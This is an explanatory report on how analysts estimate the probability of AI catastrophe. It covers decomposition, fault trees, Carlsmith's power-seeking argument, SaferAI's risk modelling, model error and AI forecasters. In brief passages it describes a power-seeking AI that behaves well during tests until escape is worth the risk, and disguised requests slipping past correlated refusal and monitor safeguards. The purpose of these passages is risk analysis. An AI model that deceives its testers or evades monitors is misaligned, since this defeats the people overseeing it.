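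An estimate that combines good data with guesses can depend almost entirely on the guesses. In the ASSURANCE project, one team estimated how often a break would occur at a truck's unloading arm by dividing the accident into four causes. General failure data existed only for a mechanical rupture of the arm, which the team had first put at about one in a million per year. It had to guess how often a truck would move by accident, a flange would be defective or workers would connect the flanges badly. Those guesses made up nearly all of its total of 2.1 in a thousand per year, which is about one break in 5,000 deliveries at ten deliveries a year. The lowest estimate from another team works out at one in 67 million deliveries.

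The organisers called the high figure exceptionally pessimistic, and the other five teams' estimates differed by only a factor of 40. Their agreement doesn't show that they were right, because teams that leave out the same causes will also agree.

### When experts deserve extra weight

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed research from several fields to find out when to trust experts' judgments of the risk of major accidents. They thought an expert might do better than others by having information others lack, by understanding what causes an event, or by being good at forecasting in general. For rare accidents, they found it plausible only that understanding the causes would help, and only where the causes are local and well understood. An engineer can calculate whether a structure will hold a load because a few physical laws determine the answer. Predicting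 how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is a very different task from predicting how governments will respond. Forecasting an AI catastrophe involves both kinds of task.

Rae and Alexander found large gaps in the evidence on how accurately experts judge risk. Studies that compared experts with the public usually didn't show whose answers were more accurate. Past performance can't identify the best judges of rare accidents either, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argued. Some target failure rates, such as those for aircraft software, are too low for any test to confirm. Rae and Alexander argued that an expert who accepts such a figure is really endorsing the design and the way engineers developed it.

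They also found no evidence that elaborate ways of combining experts' opinions improve accuracy. More than thirty papers had applied one such method, Bayesian belief networks, to accidents at sea. Most claimed it was more objective or less biased, but none showed that its forecasts were more accurate. The evidence on splitting a forecast into smaller questions was mixed. Small errors may cancel out and each specialist can answer the part she knows, but the split itself may be wrong.

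Rae and Alexander did find good evidence for simple averaging. If some forecasts are too high and others too low, the average will usually be closer to the truth than a forecast chosen at random. Averaging doesn't help when everyone is wrong in the same direction. The average of the NASA managers' 1 in 100,000 and the engineers' 1 in 100 is about 1 in 200, but both groups had underestimated the risk, so NASA would have done better to listen only to the engineers.

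They advised spending less effort on quantifying such risks and more on describing the dangers, the safeguards and the quality of the evidence. That approach would have suited the O-ring problem, where the erosion was a clearer warning than any probability. But numbers were useful at NASA too, where Ullian's count of failed rockets gave Feynman a strong reason not to believe managers who put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000.

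## Does breaking an AI catastrophe into steps give a better estimate?

Nuclear engineers calculated small accident probabilities from larger ones that they could partly check. Similarly, a forecaster who can't tell whether an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% or a 0.001% chance might be able to judge the probability of each step leading to one. If a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has a 38% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is about 0.3%, the median LEAP expert's figure for 2030. Most of the evidence on human forecasting concerns probabilities between 20% and 80%, so breaking the catastrophe into steps replaces one question outside that range with several inside it. In experiments, people who broke questions into steps sometimes did far better than people who answered directly, and sometimes did worse.

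### When the parts are easier than the whole

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people ten questions with answers in almanacs and fact books, such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. Some guessed the total, while others estimated several numbers that multiply to give it. In the table, an error of 10 means the typical answer was ten times too high or too low.

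| Question | True answer | Error when asked directly | Error when asked in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Circulation of the magazine *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the United States in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

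Decomposition reduced the error for five of the six questions with very large answers and increased it for three of the four with small ones. For the immigration question, people's estimates of each part varied as widely as their estimates of the total, so multiplying the parts added to the error. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommended decomposition only for numbers that are both extreme and uncertain, and only when people find the parts easier to estimate than the whole.

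A tiny probability is also an extreme and uncertain number, and they expected people to guess too high when the true value is something like one in ten million. But none of their ten questions asked for a probability. Some also had parts that an analyst could look up, such as the US population, while almost none of the steps to an AI catastrophe has a known value.

The accuracy of the product also depends on whether the errors in the steps cancel. Suppose a forecaster estimates the probabilities of six steps, and each estimate is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some estimates will usually be too high and others too low, and the product will typically be off by a factor of 1.5^√6, or about 2.7. If all six are too high by that factor, the product will be about 11 times too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* describes multiplication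 as especially sensitive to such correlated errors. Someone who trusts AI companies more than they deserve will probably underestimate several steps at once. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* gives a formula for the random part of the error, which an analyst can compare with the error of a direct estimate, but no such formula will reveal a shared bias.

### Missing branches and extra ones

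A forecaster can also divide a catastrophe into separate causes, any one of which would be enough, as engineers do in a fault tree. But the forecaster may forget a cause. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group of mechanics saw seven main branches, including ignition faults, fuel faults, vandalism and "all other problems", and divided 100 imaginary breakdowns among them. Another group saw the same tree without three of the branches. If the first group had assigned 40 breakdowns to those three branches, the second group should have added 40 to "all other problems". *Fault trees sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation* reported that people were quite insensitive to what was missing.

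In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error but still did not fully correct for the missing branches. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) attributes much of the error to memory, since people find it harder to think of unlisted causes. An AI expert who sees a list with a cyberattack, an engineered pandemic and a loss of control will therefore probably assign too little probability to "anything else". The psychologists could measure the mechanics' error because they had the full tree, which nobody has for AI.

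Adding branches distorts estimates too. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they split it in two. Tversky and Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more probable. For example, people judge death from "heart disease, cancer, or other natural causes" to be more likely than death from "natural causes".

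People might have taken the named causes as a hint from the researchers. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler assigned questions by chance, using the last digit of each person's phone number. Someone whose number ended in 3, for example, estimated what share of couples have three children. The estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. The effect isn't universal, though. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues describe experiments in which the probabilities of an event and its opposite sometimes added up to more than 100% and sometimes to less.

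The psychologist Craig Fox and the decision analyst Robert Clemen found that people tend to start by giving every listed category an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little, so their answers depend on which categories are listed. This may have raised the estimates of catastrophe in the Delphi study of AI risks, which used five levels of severity.

An analyst can raise an estimate just by listing causes. An expert might give AI catastrophe a 1% chance overall, but if she enters 0.5% for each of eight named causes because she is reluctant to go lower, her total will be about 4%. Splitting a single cause into steps tends to lower the estimate, because each extra step multiplies it by a number below one.

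### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known chain of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered AI systems that make plans, understand how power over people works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. He worried that such systems would seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. He estimated the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones had happened. The table shows his estimates and those a group of superforecasters gave for the same questions in 2023.

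| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
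| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.52% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.21% |

Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A revision of this size can come from modest changes to the individual steps, since raising the probability of each of the first five by about 15% (from 40% to 46%, for example) doubles the product.

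By an existential catastrophe he meant one that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilisation. That could happen even if most people survived, so it is a different event from the death of a tenth of humanity. Whether losing power permanently would be that bad is partly a moral question, so a good forecasting record is little evidence of who is right on the last step.

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, ran the superforecasters' project, and Carlsmith's employer paid for it. The forecasters first worked alone, then questioned one another's answers on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023. They thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but were much more confident that people would contain those systems.

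The product of their median answers is 0.21%, but their median estimate for all six steps together was 1%, nearly five times as high. As with LEAP's medians, this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two steps. The first answers 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% for both. The median for each step is 20%, and the product of those medians is 4%. But multiplying each person's own answers gives 18%, 18% and 4%, and the median of those products is 18%.

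Even the 1% may depend on how the organisers framed the question. Asked separately, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance. The later date, 2200, could explain the whole difference from 1%, or the use of fewer steps could explain some of it.

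### Small changes multiply

When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of six steps, small changes in each step change the total a lot. If every step has a 40% chance, the total is 0.4%. At 50% it is 1.6%, and at 60% it is 4.7%. Few people could defend choosing 50% over 40% for a question like whether humanity would regain control after a trillion dollars of damage. But an error of that size at every step, in the same direction, changes the total about fourfold.

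Carlsmith tried low and high values for his steps and got overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations came to mind.

By the same arithmetic, modest disagreements about each step can multiply into a huge disagreement about the total. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 35 times the superforecasters'. If each estimate were split into six equally likely steps, the experts would give each step 39% and the superforecasters 22%. Two sensible people could easily disagree that much about each step, but it would be odd for the same person to give the lower probability all six times for unrelated reasons.

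Twelve other reviewers, including AI researchers and philosophers, went through Carlsmith's argument, and their totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% to the third step and 0.5% to the fifth. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for each of those two steps, his total would have been 32,000 times higher. His estimate still depended on very small probabilities for two of the steps, which nobody can check either.

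The steps are more useful for finding out why people disagree. Two reviewers arrived at about 2%. One gave a 10% chance that the dangerous systems would exist by 2070, but a 95% chance that they would do enormous damage if the first three steps came true. The other gave 90% and 10% for the same steps. Their totals don't show that fast progress in AI should alarm the first reviewer much more than the second.

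Steps also make an estimate easier to update. Someone who thinks that progress since 2021 has settled the first two steps can set them to 100%. Carlsmith's other four numbers then multiply to 9.9%, and the superforecasters' to 0.29%.

### Are the totals too low?

Breaking a catastrophe into many steps can make it seem much less likely than it is. A person gives each step a moderate probability, and multiplying them produces a tiny number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, has called this mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

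Breaking a catastrophe into steps can make the estimate too low, partly because people hesitate to give very high probabilities. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is about 90%. A cautious person who enters 90% for each step gets about 35%.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have really happened. Suppose the world is either careless with AI, in which case each of six steps has an 80% chance, or careful, in which case each has a 20% chance, and the two are equally likely. Before anything happens, each step has a 50% chance. Multiplying six of those gives 1.6%, but the right answer is

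0.5 × 0.8⁶ + 0.5 × 0.2⁶ ≈ 13%.

Once the first step has happened, the world is probably careless, so the chance of the second is 68%, and the chance of each later step rises towards 80% as the steps before it happen. Someone who enters 50% for every step ignores this evidence from the earlier steps.

Nate Soares, one of the twelve reviewers, thought Carlsmith had the argument backwards, because many things have to go right for humanity to survive. If survival needs six things and each has an 80% chance, humanity's chance of surviving is only 26%. Daniel Kokotajlo, another reviewer, also worried about the fallacy. His answers to the six steps multiply to 44%, but he put the overall chance of catastrophe at 65%.

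Carlsmith replied that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that some events do need many things to happen. He also rewrote his argument with three steps instead of six and got about 5% again. This is a weak test, as he admitted, because he was used to thinking about the original six steps and had tried to keep his answers consistent. A better test would be to randomly assign people who had never seen the argument to a three-step or a six-step version.

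The other complaint is that the chain leaves out routes to disaster. AI systems could seek power even if companies had little incentive to build them, for instance if scientists made one out of curiosity. Carlsmith accepted that multiplying his steps gives only a lower bound, even for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and said he would add a percentage point or two. His estimate also excludes people using AI to do harm. That omission is serious when estimating the chance that AI leads to the death of a tenth of humanity, because an engineered pandemic is one of the most obvious ways that could happen.

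Both complaints imply that a low probability reached by multiplying the steps in one long chain is weak evidence that the total risk is low. Neither shows that a direct guess is better, because someone who simply says "1%" may also have forgotten a route to catastrophe, and nobody can see which one.

### Scenarios with measurements

A newer approach tries to connect the steps to data. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method developed at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. They worked it out mainly for criminals who use AI in cyberattacks and calculated the risk of each scenario as

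frequency of attempts × probability that every step succeeds × harm from a success.

Suppose 50 criminal groups each try a certain attack four times a year. The attack has five steps, with chances of success of 60%, 50%, 40%, 70% and 30%, so it succeeds 2.5% of the time, or about five times a year. If each success does $2 million of damage, the expected loss is about $10 million a year. If an AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the last step's chance of success to 60%, the expected loss quadruples.

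The analysts first chose scenarios. Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack allowed 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they picked a few that seemed plausible and representative. They then estimated the risk without AI from past incidents and expert advice. To test the expert advice, they secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one person in a field with many past attacks to learn from.

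Next, the analysts estimate how much AI adds. For each step, they choose an AI benchmark that requires similar skills. Experts then consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimate the chance that criminals would complete the step if they had access to an AI model that can do that task but nothing harder. The experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They can revise their answers after a discussion. When a company releases a new model, the analysts look up its benchmark score and read off the corresponding probability.

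Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for every part of the model from the experts' ranges and calculates the result, which gives a range for the total. Each time, it takes all the values from the same expert to avoid mixing different people's assumptions. Experts may need a month of part-time work for a single scenario.

Murray and colleagues had to decide how finely to divide each attack. Small steps are easier to match with a test, and they show where a defence would help most. But an expert who judges a whole stage, such as breaking into a network, can allow for methods she hasn't consciously listed. If the analysts split that stage into steps, their estimate leaves out any method they didn't include. They therefore left a stage whole when they had data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers carry it out.

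Models of this kind normally include a "leak", an extra probability for routes that nobody has modelled. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledged they had not found every route. This is like removing "all other problems" from the fault tree. Omitting the leak may make little difference to estimates for common cybercrimes, but if the modelled routes to a catastrophe add up to 0.01%, a leak of 0.1% would account for most of the risk.

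They also favoured scenarios that had been common in the past, which they thought reasonable for forecasts one year ahead. Their ranges cover uncertainty about the average loss, so they expected to underestimate the risk from rare, enormous losses and recommended modelling those separately. An AI catastrophe would be both unprecedented and enormous, so the method is weakest for the kind of event the tournaments ask about.

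### What researchers can measure

Applied to a catastrophe, the method would have some data for every part except the leak, but never enough to replace judgment.

| Part | What researchers can measure | What remains judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Past attacks and known criminal or terrorist groups | How many people, or AI systems, would try to kill on a huge scale |
| Steps | Test scores, experiments on how much AI helps people with a task, and how often hired attackers get past safeguards | How well success in a test predicts success in the world |
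| Harm | Losses from past attacks and epidemics | Whether an incident would grow until a tenth of humanity had died |
| Leak | Nothing directly | How much probability to add |

Test scores are the easiest of these to collect, and people can mistake them for the risk itself. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, stress that a score is an input to a risk model, and that the output should be a probability and an amount of harm. A high score in biology doesn't show whether anyone with access to the AI model wants to start a pandemic or could obtain the materials.

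The method has even less data to draw on for loss of control. A cybercrime model can start from the rate of attacks before AI and estimate the increase, but loss of control of advanced AI has no earlier rate to use as a baseline.

### Opponents and shared weaknesses

Engineers know what every pump and valve in a reactor is for, because other engineers designed them. Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no blueprint like this for their models. Developers train a model by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until its outputs improve, and can explain only a little of how the model works, so they can't list its parts and look up how often each one fails.

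Unlike pump failures in a plant, attacks are aimed at the weakest point. Suppose there are three ways to get dangerous help from an AI model, with success rates of 1%, 1% and 10%. An attacker who picks at random succeeds 4% of the time, and one who has researched which way works best succeeds 10% of the time. Attackers can also try repeatedly. With a 1% chance per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and people who learn from their failures will do better.

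The number of attackers also depends on how easy the attack is. Suppose an attack is equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If it is easy, there will be 100 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success. If it is hard, there will be 10 attempts a year, each with a 1% chance. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of success gives about three successes a year, but the true average is about five. Murray and colleagues acknowledged that they had not modelled this link.

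In Carlsmith's scenario, the opponent is the AI system itself. He contrasted such a system with radioactive contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking AI system might behave well in tests, and for a long time after its release, until the chance of success was worth the risk of discovery. Thousands of trials without a failure would then be very little evidence of safety, because the rule of three only applies if the system behaves the same way later as it does in tests.

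The safeguards may also fail together, as a reactor's backups do in a common-cause failure. A company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, have a second model monitor the conversation and have a third check the records. If each misses one attack in a hundred and they fail independently, one attack in a million gets past all three. But if the company built all three from the same underlying model, a disguised request that gets past one may get past the others. If half of the attacks that get past the first safeguard also get past the other two, one attack in 200 succeeds, which is 5,000 times as many. Developers can measure part of this overlap by attacking all the safeguards at once instead of testing each separately. This test will cover only the attacks that the testers thought of, and the company will need to repeat it when it replaces the model.

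## Can a risk be smaller than the chance that the reasoning is wrong?

An engineer who multiplies several probabilities and gets one in a million has calculated the risk assuming that her reasoning is right. She may have made a mistake, which analysts call model error, like the engineers who left whole hazards out of their reactor studies. If one study in a hundred contains a serious mistake, her chance of having made one is 10,000 times the risk she calculated.

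### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used a standard rule of probability to include that chance. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* if not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a physicist calculates a one-in-a-million chance that an experiment causes a disaster. There is a 1% chance that her argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is 0.1%. The total is

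0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possible flaw.

The result depends mostly on the risk if the argument is flawed, which is also the hardest number to supply:

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,001 |
| 1% | 101 |
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 0.001% | 1.1 |

One way to choose the probability that applies if an argument is unsound is to ask what a person would have believed without the argument. Scott Alexander took this approach in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He pointed out that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can use it to lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most. If she started at 0.1%, she can't go below 0.001%, however small a probability the argument gives.

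A flaw could also mean that the calculated risk was too high, but this hardly matters when the estimate is already tiny. The physicist's estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, but if the true risk is 0.1%, it is too low by nearly a thousand in a million.

### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence on how often experts make serious mistakes. Journals had retracted about six in every 100,000 papers in a large medical database. Researchers estimated that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Most retractions between 1982 and 2002 were for honest errors. Hospital staff got the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though such mistakes can kill. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.

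None of these is quite the right rate to use in the formula. Many of the statistical errors were rounding or copying mistakes, which may not change a paper's conclusion, and retraction counts leave out flaws that nobody has noticed. A 1% chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable guess for a careful argument, but nobody has measured how often risk assessments have one.

It helps to consider separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model applies it properly and whether the calculation is correct. If the chances of these are 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the whole argument has a 98.4% chance of being sound. The physicist Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat inside it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one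 program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

### Would the bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic bomb might start nuclear fusion in the air or the sea that would spread around the world. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that this could not happen. In 1946, the year after the first bomb test, Teller and two others reported that the heated air would always lose energy as radiation faster than the fusion of nitrogen could supply it (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

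People often attach a probability of three in a million to this story. The figure comes from Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) doubted that anyone had calculated such a figure. He noted that the 1946 report contains no probability and no results from which to derive one. He asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". But Compton apparently never corrected the interview. Bethe had already rejected the figure in print, as Discover's *The Fear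 of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The number has also changed in retelling, and Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million.

Bethe was right about the physics, but an argument that something is impossible can contain a mistake or an omission even when its conclusion is correct. Teller and his co-authors admitted that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way than they had analysed, and wanted more research. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions, and its physicists found fusion even less likely than Teller's group had assumed. The group had also overlooked a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. Bomb tests later doubled the amount of this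 carbon in the atmosphere, but the reaction could not set the air on fire.

### The Castle Bravo test

Eight years after the ignition report, scientists at the same laboratory, Los Alamos, badly underestimated the power of a hydrogen bomb. They expected Castle Bravo, which the United States tested on March 1, 1954, to release the energy of four to eight million tonnes of TNT, but it released 15 million. The designers had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would contribute nothing, but it supplied more energy than the other form of lithium, which they were counting on. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

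Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, used this case to question how well the scientists had handled the ignition risk. They had spent longer on the Bravo calculation than on the ignition calculation, and they knew more about fusion by then. The wartime calculations were also secret, so nobody outside the project could review them, and the scientists had a strong reason to hope the bomb was safe to test. Ord thought the chance of a major error should have been below 1% and doubted that it was.

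We can't estimate an error rate from Bravo alone, because people remember it for having gone wrong. The Bravo team was also trying to predict the energy of the explosion, while Teller's group deliberately assumed that fusion was easier than they expected. An error of the same size is less dangerous in a cautious calculation like theirs.

### Particle colliders

Around 2000, some people feared that the RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into a different kind of matter. Two groups of physicists argued that if this were possible, cosmic rays hitting other matter would already have destroyed the Moon or many stars. One group, Dar and colleagues, concluded that the risk was below two in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life.

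Kent objected that this limit was far too high. With six billion people on Earth, a two-in-100-million chance of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Dar's group had also written that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but their limit would allow a 63% chance of destroying the Earth over that period.

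The other group, Busza and colleagues, at first said that a limit of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew such reassurances after Kent criticised them, but he understood that the government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the first version.

These figures were upper limits, and the true risk could have been zero. They also rested on assumptions about how strangelets would form and behave, and neither group had estimated how likely those assumptions were to be right. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar's group. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far more than the calculated risk.

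The argument from the Earth's survival had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could observe the Earth's destruction, so people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion held despite the gap, as it had with ignition.

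Physicists took more care with the next machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which some feared would create a black hole. Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons not to worry. Several theories imply that tiny black holes evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then the Earth would already have stopped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which can describe the risk only if the physics is right.

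Ord and colleagues thought the case for safety was still incomplete. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and the argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument. But even if the safety report was flawed, a disaster would require black holes to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly. A physicist could reasonably put the chance of all three well below 0.15%.

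### When a tiny probability is reasonable

The formula allows risks smaller than one in a million. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but no known mechanism connects the two, and not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world. The organisers of a lottery with a billion tickets might cheat, but a player has no reason to think they would favour her ticket, so her chance of winning is still one in a billion.

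A tiny estimate can also be reasonable when it covers a short period. The 2026 LEAP panel's median estimate of a 0.3% chance of AI catastrophe by 2030 works out to about two in a million per day.

Several independent arguments can reduce the chance of being wrong much further than one can. If the physicist in the first example has two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The total risk then falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. But if half of each argument's possible flaws would also ruin the other, the total is about 6 in a million. Kent warned of this problem in the Brookhaven case, where the evidence from the Moon and stars relied partly on the same theory as the other arguments. He had recommended in an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that some people be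 given the job of looking for flaws.

Ord and colleagues also applied the reasoning to their own paper. In their main example, it raises a calculated risk from one in a billion to one in a million. A reader who thinks the paper has only a 10% chance of being right should still raise the estimate to about one in ten million.

### Low and high estimates for AI

The table shows how five estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe change after adjusting for the chance that the reasoning behind them is flawed. Every adjustment uses a 5% chance of a flaw and a 2% risk of catastrophe if there is one. Both figures are only illustrations.

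| Calculated chance of catastrophe | Chance after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.195% |
| 10% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 85.6% |
| 99.9% | 95.0% |

An allowance for faulty reasoning that roughly doubles an estimate of 0.1% would raise an estimate of one in a million about a thousandfold. To keep the smaller estimate from more than doubling, a forecaster with a 5% chance of being wrong would have to put the risk if they are wrong at about one in 50,000 or less. Such a low figure is much harder to defend for AI than for a pencil, because researchers have described ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and some think one is likely.

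Not every low forecast should be raised this way, though. Unlike a calculation, a forecaster's personal probability should already include the chance that her reasoning is wrong. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a one-in-a-million chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030, and may have considered such doubts. The AI experts' median was 0.02%, or 200 in a million. If a superforecaster thinks there is even a 1% chance that the experts' figure is right, that possibility alone adds two in a million to her probability, which is twice her whole estimate. To give one in a million, she has to be more than 99% sure that the experts are wrong.

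The same test lowers very high estimates. If someone calculates a 99.9% chance of catastrophe, the doubts in the table raise the chance of avoiding it from 0.1% to 5%. Estimates around 10% barely change. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price considered the worry that people could use tiny chances of disaster to prohibit almost anything. He thought it irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. His reasoning applies to estimates around 10% but not to an estimate of one in a million.

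### A "Compton constant" for AI

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Tegmark and three colleagues proposed calculating the probability that people lose control of superintelligent AI, which they named the Compton constant. They had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in simple games and measured how often the supervision worked. They suggested that the same method, applied to more realistic tests, could be used to estimate the probability. The paper repeats Compton's supposed figure as three in 100,000, ten times the number in Buck's interview, though it calls the story apocryphal.

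Tegmark wanted AI companies to do such calculations before they build superintelligence. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as saying that it isn't enough for them to say "we feel good about it". He put the probability that highly advanced AI would threaten humanity at 90%. If there is a 30% chance that the reasoning behind that figure is flawed, and the risk would then be 5%, the total risk is about 65%. This is still very high, but the chance of escaping the threat rises from 10% to 35%.

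A published calculation would let outsiders check the assumptions, which they can't do with a company's general assurance. Tegmark also wanted several companies to agree on a standard method. That would make their results easier to compare, but a flaw in the method would affect all of them. The calculation's main assumption would be that success in tests predicts control over a system far more capable than any the researchers had tested.

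Governments could use such estimates to set limits. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Both figures are assumptions, not forecasts. If a government set the cap at 10%, a 1% chance of a flaw in the assessment could add at most one percentage point to the risk. If it set the cap at one in a million, the assessors would also have to show that a catastrophe was very unlikely even if their main argument was wrong.

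## Can AI systems estimate these probabilities better than people?

Since September 2026, AI models have produced weekly estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, publishes them as the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). On questions about the next few weeks or months, the best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people, but neither group has had any AI catastrophes to practise on.

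### Ordinary questions

The institute also runs ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between AI forecasters and superforecasters. Some of its questions are generated automatically from data such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often require judgment about one-off events.

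The superforecasters in this comparison last answered in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from their scores, and it admits that this gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment complained in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers.

Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the current market price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than that price, and none did better after correcting for the number of comparisons. A forecaster can therefore score well by staying close to the price. That doesn't help with AI catastrophe, where market prices are a poor guide.

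*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters from Metaculus, a forecasting website, with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A year earlier they had won by 20 points. In the individual rankings, people still took the top four places.

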